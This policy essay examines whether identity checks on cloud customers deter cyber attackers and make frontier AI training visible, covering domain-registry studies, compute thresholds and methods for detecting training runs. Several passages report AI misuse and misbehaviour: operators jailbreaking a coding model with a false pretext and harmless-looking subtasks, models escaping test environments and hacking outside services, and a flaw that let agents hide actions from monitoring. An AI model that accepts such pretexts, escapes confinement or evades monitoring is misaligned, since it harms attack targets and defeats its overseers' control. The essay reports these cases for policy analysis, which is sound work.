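Denmark's registry is the most encouraging case. In November 2017, an analysis for the registry found 3,075 probable scam shops with .dk addresses, 6.73 percent of all active shops in the zone. The registry then tightened its identity checks for Danish and foreign customers. By the end of March 2018, the number had fallen by 85 percent, to 475, according to DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone*. DIFO is responsible for the registry, so it was assessing its own work, and it did not say where the scammers had gone. More recent figures from the registry, now called Punktum dk, suggest that the zone has stayed clean, with only 7 of more than 3,500 domains on Danish blocking lists ending in .dk.

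Identity checks don't stop criminals from breaking into someone else's site. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found 168 abused .dk domains over three months and classified only 15 of them as registered with malicious intent. Missing registrar data may have hidden some malicious registrations, but the figures are consistent with strict checks leaving hijacking as the main form of abuse.

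For much of 2007 and 2008, anyone could buy a Chinese (.cn) domain for one yuan, about 15 US cents, with few documents, and spammers bought them in large numbers. On 14 December 2009, the Chinese registry began to require paper documents and validation. The lowest price also rose to about 69 yuan.

Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, combined collections of spam with domain registration records to track spammers through the change. New registrations of .cn domains for spam almost disappeared within days. Spammers used up their existing .cn domains over about six weeks, then switched to Russia's .ru, where registrations rose to the earlier Chinese level. The total volume of spam did not change.

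Since the price and the document requirements changed together, the study can't separate their effects. Together, they worked for .cn but had no measurable benefit for the people who received the spam. Attackers could similarly stockpile cloud accounts before a rule takes effect. The 2024 proposal also covered existing accounts, but providers would probably have had a year to comply.

The most detailed statistical study, *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), covers many registries. It examines 14,474 domains that phishers registered through 31 registrars, drawn from reports between August 2023 and January 2024. It counts the malicious domains for each combination of registrar and domain ending, such as .top domains from one registrar, and uses a regression to relate the counts to prices, payment methods, restrictions and checks.

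The regression coefficient for registration restrictions was −1.01, which means that combinations with restrictions had about 63 percent fewer malicious domains than otherwise similar ones without them. Checking before the purchase that a customer's e-mail address or telephone number worked was associated with a 70 percent reduction. Registrars that let customers open accounts or register domains automatically, through a programming interface, had about five times as many malicious domains.

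The result for e-mail and telephone checks complicates the case for a KYC duty. A disposable e-mail address does almost nothing to identify someone, yet this check was associated with a larger fall than the restrictions were. The inconvenience itself may deter phishers, especially those who want to register hundreds of domains automatically. If so, cloud providers could get much of the benefit without asking customers for passports.

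These percentages can also look large when total crime stays the same. Suppose ten registries each have 100 phishing domains. One introduces strict checks, and phishers move 63 of its domains to the other nine registries, seven to each. The strict registry now has 37 phishing domains, about 65 percent fewer than the 107 at each of the others, but the total is still 1,000. Nosyk and colleagues warn that if strict checks became universal, criminals might turn to identity theft or to breaking into legitimate websites.

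### False names and other people's accounts

NSTAC describes three ways an attacker can get a cloud server: as an ordinary customer, with a stolen identity or credit card, or by taking over a legitimate customer's account. An identity check at sign-up makes the first way harder for an attacker who wants to stay anonymous. It also means that a stolen credit card is not enough without matching documents. But it does little to prevent account takeovers, because the real owner has already passed the check. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a robust criminal market in stolen cloud credentials, many of them for dormant accounts.

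The easiest way to evade the checks in the 2024 proposal might have been to claim to be American, because providers would have checked that claim less strictly than a foreign identity. According to NSTAC, an attacker can support the claim with an American internet address, telephone number and postal address, all of which are easy to get. The committee concluded that rules aimed at foreigners would give attackers even more reason to pose as American. Verifying everyone would remove that incentive, but the statute behind the rule concerns foreign interests, and millions of American customers would then have to prove their identity.

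Malicious foreign users can also use front companies to get around customer checks. In April 2025, Reuters reported that North Korean hackers had registered two companies, Blocknovas in New Mexico and Softglide in New York, under false names and addresses. They used the companies to approach software developers with fake job offers and infect their computers. Under the 2024 proposal, cloud providers would still have had to look for the owners of these companies, even though they were registered in the United States. But a provider that asked Blocknovas for its owner would have received a fictitious American's name and address, and would have needed an independent way to discover that they were false. The shell-company experiment suggests that sellers of companies often can't help identify the owners, because they never asked who they were.

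NSTAC also heard that a KYC duty would enlarge the market for stolen identities, which is plausible. Higher demand could make attackers pay more for a good false identity, but more people who had nothing to do with cloud computing would have their identities stolen.

### Moving to another country

An attacker who finds American checks too troublesome can rent servers elsewhere. Some providers, known as bulletproof hosts, knowingly lease servers to criminals and ignore complaints. Sanctions do not always put them out of business. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* describes how a German network kept providing connections to Aeza International, a hosting company under American and British sanctions. The network said Aeza was not its contractual customer and that it complied with German law.

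The domain studies suggest that high-volume criminals would move readily, but not every move would mean the checks had failed. A bulletproof host abroad gives attackers less cover than an American server. Its traffic looks foreign, and network operators may already block its addresses. American intelligence agencies also have more freedom to collect information abroad than at home. NSTAC acknowledged that a move abroad would create opportunities for agencies with a foreign focus but make things harder for those that depend on American legal process. Foreign providers may also refuse the voluntary cooperation that American ones now offer.

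A KYC duty is in some tension with guidance on bulletproof hosts that American and allied agencies published in 2025 through IC3, the FBI's internet crime center. The agencies recommended that network operators filter traffic from these hosts, partly in the hope of forcing criminals to use legitimate providers that respond to complaints and to the police. A KYC duty would push some of the same criminals toward bulletproof hosts. The two policies could still reinforce each other, since an attacker who can't reach victims from a bulletproof host has more to lose if legitimate providers turn them away too. That would work best if allied countries had similar checks, because otherwise an attacker could rent from a respectable company in a country without them.

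### Tracing an attacker afterwards

Supporters of identity checks can accept much of this and still defend the records, because an attacker who wipes a rented server can't erase the provider's file on who rented it. According to NSTAC, a hosting provider may be able to see billing details, the attacker's login locations and any other attack servers on the same account. The preamble adds that the rapid turnover of servers makes victims hard to identify. Investigators who can connect one malicious server to others may be able to warn companies that don't yet know they are under attack.

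Even false information can help investigators if an attacker reuses it. The Russian officers in the 2018 indictment tried to avoid a central paper trail, but they used the same pool of bitcoin to buy a VPN account and lease a server in Malaysia. They used the server to publish stolen documents and the VPN account to log into the Twitter profile of their supposed lone hacker, "Guccifer 2.0". The payments and log-ins helped to link activities that were meant to look unrelated, even though the names on the accounts were fictitious.

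That example supports keeping records more than it supports checking passports. Many providers already keep some of the payment and log-in details that the 2024 proposal would have required, because they need them to bill customers and detect fraud. A record-keeping rule would help mainly with careless providers and resellers, which may now have no useful records for investigators. Verifying identities would help most when a criminal made a mistake or used a real accomplice, whom investigators could then question.

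NSTAC concluded that the duty in Trump's 2021 order would be "unlikely to decrease" abuse by malicious foreign actors. Given the evidence from domain names, that seems too pessimistic about criminals who need cheap accounts in bulk. Checks would probably drive many of them away from American providers, although they might do as much harm from elsewhere. NSTAC is more convincing about the state-backed groups that worry investigators most, because they can afford good false identities and know how to hijack accounts. It is reasonable to hope that better records will sometimes expose a mistake by these groups. Providers could pursue much the same ends by monitoring accounts for abuse, as the proposal's exemption for abuse-deterrence programs would have allowed.

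### Training a model for attacks

The argument is different for the preamble's other threat, a foreign attacker who rents a large cluster to train a model. Whether the provider checks the attacker's identity matters only if the attacker wants a model that is better for hacking than anything already available, has the engineers, data and money to make one, and prefers renting American machines to the alternatives.

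The cost of training a frontier model alone rules out most criminals. On chips that achieve 40 percent of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, a training run at the 2023 threshold of 10^26 FLOP would need about 70 million hours of chip time. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A customer of this size can't pay with a stolen credit card and negotiates a contract with the provider's sales staff, so an identity check would be much harder to evade than it is for a small server. The check would thus be most reliable against malicious customers who can fund a frontier training run, but there may be hardly any of them.

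Attackers have cheaper ways to get help from AI. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, reported on a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state (*Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, 2025). The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases.

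The operators told the model that they worked for a legitimate security company and were running defensive tests. They broke the attack into smaller tasks that each looked harmless. According to Anthropic, the model then did 80 to 90 percent of the work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting through stolen data, while people stepped in at a few important decisions. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. The hacking tools were mostly standard open-source software.

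Anthropic is the only source for most of these details, and it sells the model in question, so the exact share of the work attributed to the model deserves some caution. Even so, a state-backed group used a commercial product rather than train its own model. The 2024 proposal would probably have missed the campaign entirely, because it did not cover customers of a finished AI model. Anthropic could detect the campaign because it could see what the operators asked the model to do, which a cloud provider that had only checked their identities could not.

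Anthropic closed the group's accounts. Attackers who use a commercial model run this risk because the developer can monitor them and cut them off. They can avoid it by using an open-weight model, whose published weights anyone can download, run privately and train further to remove refusals or improve particular skills. This training usually takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model.

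Open-weight models are slightly less capable than the best closed ones, but the lag has been short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that it averaged about three months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put it at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Both estimates are about a year old. They also describe general ability, and the gap could be wider for difficult hacking tasks.

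If free models trail the best closed models by six months, an attacker who matched the best closed model on the day their own training finished would spend $140 million or more for about half a year's advantage. Planning and training would also take months, and free models would keep improving in that time. Almost any criminal would do better to wait for free models to catch up.

An intelligence service, by contrast, might want a model that no foreign company can monitor or withdraw, trained on secret material about software vulnerabilities. It might also expect developers to restrict the hacking abilities of their best models or stop publishing weights. A six-month lead could be very valuable if the model found serious flaws in that time that nobody else knew about. This is the strongest argument for the department's premise, and a government that spends billions on intelligence could afford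 such a model.

The premise is weaker about where the state would train. A service that wants secrecy has good reason to avoid American machines, because an American court could order access to its code and data. It could use computers at home, if it has enough of them, or rent them in a country with looser customer checks. If it did choose an American provider, it would probably use a front company with real staff and a believable business plan, or spread the work over several accounts to escape notice. A thorough search for beneficial owners might expose a hastily built front, but it would be much less likely to expose an established company that secretly cooperates with the service.

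The established company need not be part of any plan to misuse the model. A foreign developer could train a general-purpose model under its own name for commercial reasons, and its government could adapt the model for hacking a year later. The provider would have no malicious customer to deter at the time of training. It could verify every document and find nothing wrong, and the only fact worth reporting to the department would be that the company was training a powerful model.

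## Customer checks as early warning of frontier training

The case for customer checks on law-abiding developers is that the checks make frontier AI training visible. Egan and Heim made this case in October 2023, shortly before Biden's order. Heim and seven co-authors, including Egan, developed it further in *Governing Through the Cloud* in March 2024.

### Two proposals for watching large training runs

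Egan and Heim wanted cloud providers to check only customers who use a very large amount of computing power. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so the threshold would have covered only a handful of models, from developers who could afford the paperwork. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if developers learned to do more with less computation or raise it if society got better at managing the risks.

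The provider would collect the kind of information a bank collects about a company, including its directors and owners, and ask in general terms what the computing power was for. It would then watch for changes, such as use that looked like training when the customer had only mentioned running a finished model.

Egan and Heim proposed that the government define "high-risk" profiles and that providers report the customers who matched them, rather than every large training run. Most of the suggested warning signs concern the customer, such as ties to a country of concern or money from an unclear source. Only one is directly about the scale of the training: a request for much more computing power than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

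Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for providers. As securers, providers would protect models from theft. The researchers judged existing precautions adequate against most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers. As record keepers, providers would store information on who used how much computing power, so that the government could follow trends and investigators could trace responsibility after an accident. As verifiers, they would compare a developer's account of its training with its use of the machines. As enforcers, they would slow, limit or cut off a customer's access. For example, a provider could withhold the machines for a run above the threshold until the developer proved it had notified the government.

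Heim and colleagues treat reporting as a separate matter. Providers would often keep their records to themselves until an authority had legal grounds to request them, but regulators could require them to report large training runs without being asked. The paper starts from Biden's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and recommends extending the checks to American developers. It does not defend the 2024 proposal's duty to verify every foreign customer. Making frontier training visible requires checks on only a few very large customers.

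Both papers rely on much the same argument, which has five premises:

- Dangerous capabilities appear mainly in models that take a very large amount of computation to train.
- Developers train these models on large clusters, which few firms can supply.
- The supplier can recognise such a training run.
- The report reaches the government early enough to matter.
- Someone in government can act on it.

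Developers with their own data centers may have no outside supplier to report them, and others may try to disguise a training run. Even if providers recognised every large run, their reports would be of little use if the amount of computation were a poor indicator of danger, the reports came too late, or nobody could act on them.

### Whether dangerous models need large training runs

A government can learn from a contract roughly how much computation a developer plans to use before there is a model to test. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says laws rely on compute thresholds mainly because the thresholds make it easy, "albeit imperfectly", to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls this function an "initial filter" and discusses capability tests as an alternative measure.

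The filter works because models generally become more capable as developers use more computation to train them. Heim and colleagues say only that new capabilities and their risks are likely to emerge first in models that require a lot of computation. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some smaller models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons or help with targeted cyber attacks. They would leave these to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to catch them would burden industry and produce more information than the government could use.

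*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, sets a stricter condition. A training threshold works only if models below it remain harmless. There are at least three reasons to doubt they will.

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Suppose the amount needed for a given skill halves every year. A skill that first takes 10^26 FLOP would take 2.5 × 10^25 after two years and about 3 × 10^24 after five. To keep detecting models with that skill, the government would have to cut its compute threshold to about a thirtieth of the original level after five years, and by then many ordinary developers might be above it.

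Reinforcement learning (RL) also makes the threshold harder to apply. Developers use it after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. In RL, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, an automatic test or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. In 2024, Heim and colleagues treated such refinement as a smaller step and concentrated on pre-training, which required the most computation. In August 2026, OpenAI put its "largest planned frontier RL run" on hold because of safety concerns, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Those concerns were about training that comes after pre-training, the stage Heim and colleagues had considered most practical to monitor.

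A foreign company could download an open-weight model and improve it with reinforcement learning on rented machines. Its rental contract would cover only the extra computation, which might be far below the threshold even if the model's total training computation was above it. The 2024 proposal did not settle how to count computation in such cases, because it left the technical conditions for the department to publish separately.

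A developer can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The new model benefits from computation that somebody else paid for. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained language models on the same sets of questions using distillation or RL. Distillation alone did worse than RL in almost all cases, but distillation followed by RL did better than either alone. The researchers could afford to test the combination only on models with at most 3 billion parameters, tiny by frontier standards. The experiment supports the idea that distillation makes later training more productive, but it can't show that a cheap model would acquire a frontier model's most dangerous skills.

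Supporters of thresholds can fairly reply that the developer with the largest cluster can use the same techniques, so a method that lets a small company match last year's best model should let a large one go further. Distillation also normally needs a stronger model to learn from. The largest training runs should therefore still reach new capabilities first, and a report on them could give the government some time to prepare before others catch up. That time might be short, since free models have been only months behind the best closed ones.

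This reply is convincing for the first model with a dangerous skill, but much less so for later ones. If the threshold rises with the frontier, the government could miss a foreign group that reproduces the skill cheaply two years later. That group might be less careful than the company that developed it first.

### Whether the report would arrive in time

Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 90 days on about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 34 percent of their peak speed. This seems a little slow, since with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, the same cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 57 days. Either way, the run would last much longer than the 15 days the 2024 proposal gave providers to file a report.

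Aurvik, the invented Swedish company, signs its contract on 1 March and starts training on 10 March. A 90-day run would end on 8 June. A report on 16 March would reach the department 84 days before the run ended, and one that came through the Singaporean reseller on 31 March would arrive 69 days before. For a 57-day run, the reports would arrive 51 and 36 days before the end. If the department asked for more information, the provider would have another 15 days to answer, but the department would still hear back before the run ended.

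The deadline works less well if the provider does not know about the run in advance. Egan and Heim suggest monitoring each customer's accumulated use, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If a customer used computing power at a steady rate and reached the threshold on day 90, the provider would get these warnings on days 45 and 72. If the provider concluded on day 72 that the customer was training a covered model and took the full 15 days to report, the department would receive the report on day 87. If the provider waited until the customer crossed the threshold, the report might not arrive until day 105, when the training could already be over.

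Egan and Heim expect such surprises to be rare. Advanced chips are scarce, so customers who want thousands of them have to order ahead. They also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it from the start.

Faster clusters could eventually make a 15-day deadline too slow. A cluster five times as fast as the one in the 57-day calculation would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 11 days. Developers often use extra speed to train larger models rather than to finish early, so their runs might still last for months. This would also be the easiest weakness in the argument for visibility to fix, because the government could require notice before training starts, which would solve most of the problem.

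Information about danger is harder to get at such an early stage. When a report is filed in the first week of training, not even the developer knows the model's abilities. The department would have plenty of time to contact Aurvik, but Aurvik could only say what abilities it hoped the model would have.

### What the department could do with a report

The customer's name and the planned number of operations would still be useful. The department could compare the run with the largest ones it knew about. Intelligence agencies could check whether the company had ties to a foreign military. If the report showed that Aurvik guarded its weights badly, officials could urge it to improve its security before there was a valuable model to steal.

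Officials could not tell from the number of operations what a model was learning. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a model that writes software or one that makes films, and the software model would be a much more obvious worry for a cybersecurity official. The provider could not supply that information without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses special hardware features, will eventually let customers prove particular facts, such as whether they ran a certain safety test, without revealing anything else. In 2024, nobody had fully validated these techniques for practical use.

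If the department concluded that Aurvik's model was dangerous, the report alone would not let it stop the training run. Heim and colleagues point out that the government had no explicit authority to make providers stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that might later be misused. The president could perhaps use the emergency powers behind the proposal, but would probably have to issue a new order first.

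Egan and Heim proposed that the government be able to make a provider pause or end its service to customers who violate the scheme. But Aurvik has answered every question truthfully, so to stop its run the government would also need a rule about when training is too dangerous to continue. Heim and colleagues included formal rules on who may use computing power at a given scale in their list of remaining work.

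There was still no general power of this kind in August 2026, when American lawmakers were stepping up their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The November 2026 rule on remote access lets the department restrict some foreign customers, but not on the basis of what they train. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule's license requirement for data centers applies when the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A Swedish company would be affected only if its ultimate parent were based in one of these places.

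The department could contact the Swedish government instead. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States could agree with close allies that providers report to the customer's own government, perhaps on condition that the two governments share some of the information. They propose this mainly to avoid privacy disputes, but it might also help with the lack of authority. Swedish officials would have more direct authority over Aurvik than American officials if Swedish or European law gave them suitable powers.

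### What led OpenAI to pause training

In August and September 2026, OpenAI twice paused some of its training because of danger. These pauses show what kind of information persuaded a developer to pause. OpenAI is an American company, so the 2024 proposal would not have required anyone to report its training.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two causes of the first pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. In early August, tests of an unreleased model called Astra showed significant advances in programming and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from these results and expert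 assessments that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a danger level in its safety policy.

OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held its largest planned RL run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after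 11-day pause over security concerns*.

A training report would have contained none of the facts that led to these decisions. An official could have learned from the number of operations and the start date that OpenAI was training a very large model, but that was already widely known. OpenAI learned about the danger by testing its models and watching what they did. The White House learned of the plan to delay Astra's release because the company "voluntarily informed the administration", an official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

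The comparison is biased, however, because it involves a company that looked for problems, found them and announced them. The government needs an outside source more when a developer does not test its models or conceals the results. Heim and colleagues warn that developers' reports may become less reliable as their incentives to obscure the truth grow. Developers can also change their voluntary commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it rolled this back in February 2026, according to Axios.

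Outsiders can learn more if a company gives them access. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026. The Straits Times reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A cloud provider could not have found these vulnerabilities by measuring OpenAI's use of computing power. However, an authority with the power to send reviewers could use training reports to decide which developers to send them to.

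### A more modest case for visibility

Egan and Heim also argue that running the scheme would help officials understand the industry they may have to regulate. Supporters can defend the reports on this ground without claiming that they would help the government stop a dangerous model. The reports would show how many foreign developers were training large models on American machines, which chips they used and how quickly their training runs were growing. Officials would know whom to talk to about managing risks and could write later rules with better information. The Commerce Department would not have to judge a particular model's danger within weeks, but it would need staff who could interpret the reports. Egan and Heim wanted a new AI unit in the department for this work.

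The other modest use is to check what developers say about themselves. Heim and colleagues compare this to a selective tax audit, in which an authority asks for evidence when something looks wrong. The cloud provider's billing records show what hardware a customer rented and for how long, and the customer would find them very difficult to falsify.

Suppose a developer states that its largest training run took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold, and its total use, estimated from its provider's records, is 1.5 × 10^26. These figures are compatible because, as Egan and Heim note, experiments may bring a developer's total computation to two to four times that of the training itself. If the estimate is 10^27, the developer should explain what it did with the rest. It might have run finished models for its customers or trained something it did not mention. If the estimate is less than the developer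 claims to have used, it must have had another source of computing power.

Such checks can verify quantities, but not most of what a government would like to know about safety. Egan and Heim hoped their scheme would help verify the voluntary commitments that leading American companies made in 2023. A provider could confirm some facts about security, since it is partly responsible for protecting the model, but it could not confirm from billing records that a developer had tested a model properly. Providers may also be unwilling to expose a developer they have invested in. Heim and colleagues think these partnerships create unusually strong incentives for false reporting, and they recommend additional outside scrutiny.

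The government also has fewer statements from developers to check than it did in 2024. Biden's order required American developers to report their large training runs, and providers' records could have served as an independent test of those reports. That requirement lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order. A foreign developer may never have told the government anything about its models, so a provider's report might be the first the department heard of them.

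## Whether a provider can recognise a frontier training run

Before a provider can report a training run, it has to know that a foreign customer is training a model and that the model is large enough to require a report. The 2024 proposal left the definition of "large enough" to interpretive rules that the Commerce Department would publish later. Executive Order 14110 set provisional conditions to apply until the department set permanent ones.

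### The provisional conditions

Section 4.2(c)(iii) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), sets two conditions, and a model had to meet both:

- Training the model takes more than 10^26 operations, with either whole numbers or floating-point numbers.
- The developer trains it on a cluster in a single data center, with networking of over 100 gigabits per second between the machines and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

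These conditions do not fit together well. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, about 7.8 million seconds, on Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, and achieves 40 percent of that peak. The developer needs

10^26 FLOP ÷ (7.8 × 10^6 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second) ≈ 32,000 chips.

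Together, 32,000 chips have a peak of 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, about a third of the order's threshold of 10^20. Nobody would have to report the run, even though it would be big enough, because the cluster would be too slow.

A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second would need 100,000 of these chips and would finish the same run in 29 days. A developer who took three months could train an identical model without meeting the speed condition. A 90-day run would meet it only at about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the total in the order. Newer chips would not change this, because the developer would need fewer of them for the same combined peak.

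The result also depends on which number format the government counts, because chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers and the order names no format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. At 8 bits, the 32,000 chips would peak at 6.4 × 10^19, still below the reporting threshold. Nvidia advertises double that speed for calculations that can skip certain zeros, which would bring the cluster to 1.3 × 10^20 and make the run reportable. But developers seldom train this way, and the order refers to capacity "for training AI", so a provider could argue that the highest figure does not apply.

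The number format could decide whether a real cluster meets the speed condition. The cluster of 60,000 H100s that Heim and colleagues used as an example would meet it with 8-bit numbers but not with 16-bit ones. Export controls largely avoid this problem by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets a threshold of 12 million TPP.

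The department could have fixed these problems in its interpretive rules by naming a format and lowering or dropping the speed condition. It would have had to do so before the duty began, because a provider facing large penalties needs to know which training runs the duty covers.

### What a provider sees

A cloud provider already records a lot about how customers use its machines, mostly to bill accurately and keep the equipment working. Heim and colleagues used privacy policies and conversations with providers to sort this information by who collects it and how easily a customer could falsify it.

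| Information | Does the provider have it? | Could the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment and log-in details | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
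| Code, training data and settings | No | Does not arise |

A provider can learn about a training run from the contract. Customers can rent machines on demand, by the second or the hour, or reserve them for days or months. A customer who wants tens of thousands of chips has to discuss dates, location and networking with the provider. The provider also knows which machines can communicate with one another, and it meters the data that enters and leaves the cluster.

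A provider can use the number of chips and the rental period to calculate the largest training run a customer could have carried out. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate "compute accounting". It gives only an upper limit, because a customer who rents 32,000 H100s for 90 days would get the same bill for one run of 10^26 operations, a hundred runs of 10^24, or serving a chatbot to millions of users.

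The upper limit is still useful because it rules out nearly every customer. A customer with 500 chips would need more than 15 years to reach 10^26 operations at the same efficiency. The provider can therefore concentrate on the few customers with enough hardware.

For those few, the provider still needs to find out what the machines are doing. Large providers do not routinely read their customers' code or data, and they can know little about what customers are running even where training is the main business. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform on which the provider knew which machines each customer had rented, but not how many training jobs the customer was running or which machines each job used.

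### Telling training from other work

A provider may be able to recognise training from the pattern of a cluster's power use. The chips all calculate, then exchange results so that every copy of the model receives the same adjustment, then start again. They use more power while calculating than while waiting for the exchange, so the cluster's power use rises and falls with each round. When a finished model answers questions from the public, requests arrive at irregular times and the work is less uniform.

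Training and inference also differ in their network traffic. According to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), training produces medium-to-large flows of data, while inference sends small-to-medium messages that have to arrive quickly. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes the power needs of training and inference as comparable, with the main difference in how they vary over time. A provider would therefore learn little from total electricity use and would have to examine how it fluctuates.

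Researchers have tested such signals at several scales, starting with a single chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. The most recognisable step was the update of the model's weights, which does not happen during inference.

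A provider could install such probes because it owns its chips, but it would need physical access to each chip it monitored. Using the readings that the chips already supply is cheaper. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine of these readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 test runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The runs used up to eight chips working together.

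Their classifier correctly identified whether a job was training 98.2 percent of the time, and it mistook 3.06 percent of other jobs for training. It was at least 99.4 percent accurate on ordinary jobs run on types of chip it had not seen before, which matters because providers keep buying new chips. It did less well on some jobs that the researchers had deliberately disguised.

Both experiments were on the scale of eight chips, far short of 32,000. Heim and colleagues had warned that in earlier studies of this kind, researchers ran the jobs themselves and tended to use more uniform software and data than real customers do. Providers may also be unable to collect some of the readings. The 2024 proposal covered the rental of whole machines, on which the customer may control all the software. The provider may then have to rely on power and network traffic.

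Jiang and colleagues analysed network traffic at a much larger scale, on a commercial platform where they had installed their system in October 2024. Their software uses one minute of traffic to group the chips that exchange data, because chips in different training jobs do not need to communicate. It then works out from pauses in the traffic when each round of training ends. The researchers, some of whom work for Huawei Cloud, report 100 percent accuracy in identifying the jobs and an error of less than 0.3 percent in reconstructing their timing.

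That is impressive for software that never sees the customer's code. However, the platform exists for training, so the software only had to separate training jobs from one another. It finds jobs by grouping chips that communicate, and does not check whether they are training a model or running one. A provider with a mix of customers would need an additional test.

The most relevant experiment for a whole data center is a simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) modelled a facility where one large job accounts for 90 percent of the AI computing power and many small jobs share the rest. It tested whether software could distinguish training from inference in the large job using only five minutes of readings of the facility's total power.

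In the researchers' model, a round of training takes about a second, but the time drifts as chips heat up or networks become congested. A method that looked for a fixed rhythm detected 98 percent of training runs without drift but only 59 percent with slight drift. The researchers adapted a sonar technique that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs at every level of drift they tried, with false alarms in 1 percent of the five-minute periods without a large training run. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second.

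These results come from simulated electricity use. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from published work, but they had to write their own model of inference and have not compared it with real measurements. A real inference service's electricity use might look more like that of training than it does in their simulation.

The experiments support Heim and colleagues' 2024 judgement that providers could probably recognise large training runs, at least when customers do not try to hide them. But none of the experiments tested the hardest ordinary case, which is distinguishing a frontier training run from an equally large inference service on real machines.

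### False alarms and confidentiality

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if training runs are rare. Suppose a provider runs a classifier with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates on 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are training runs. It would probably find all 10, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 990 jobs, so three out of four reports would be wrong. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high, given what a false report to a regulator could mean for a customer.

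Combining repeated measurements can reduce false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute period means about three false alarms a day at a facility that only runs finished models. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test that accumulates evidence over the whole day. It raised a false alarm on 3 of 2,000 simulated days.

More measurements will not help if an inference job really does look like training. Companies sometimes run a finished model on a large batch of material, for example to evaluate it. The chips may then work in step, with regular pauses to exchange data. Kimpson and colleagues point out that their method detects a regular schedule, whatever causes it, so it could also flag batch inference.

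Reinforcement learning can lead a provider to underestimate how much of a job's computation counts toward the threshold. The proposal defines training broadly enough to include reinforcement learning, but the job might look like inference while the model is attempting tasks. The provider could then leave out that computation even if it recognises the job as a training run.

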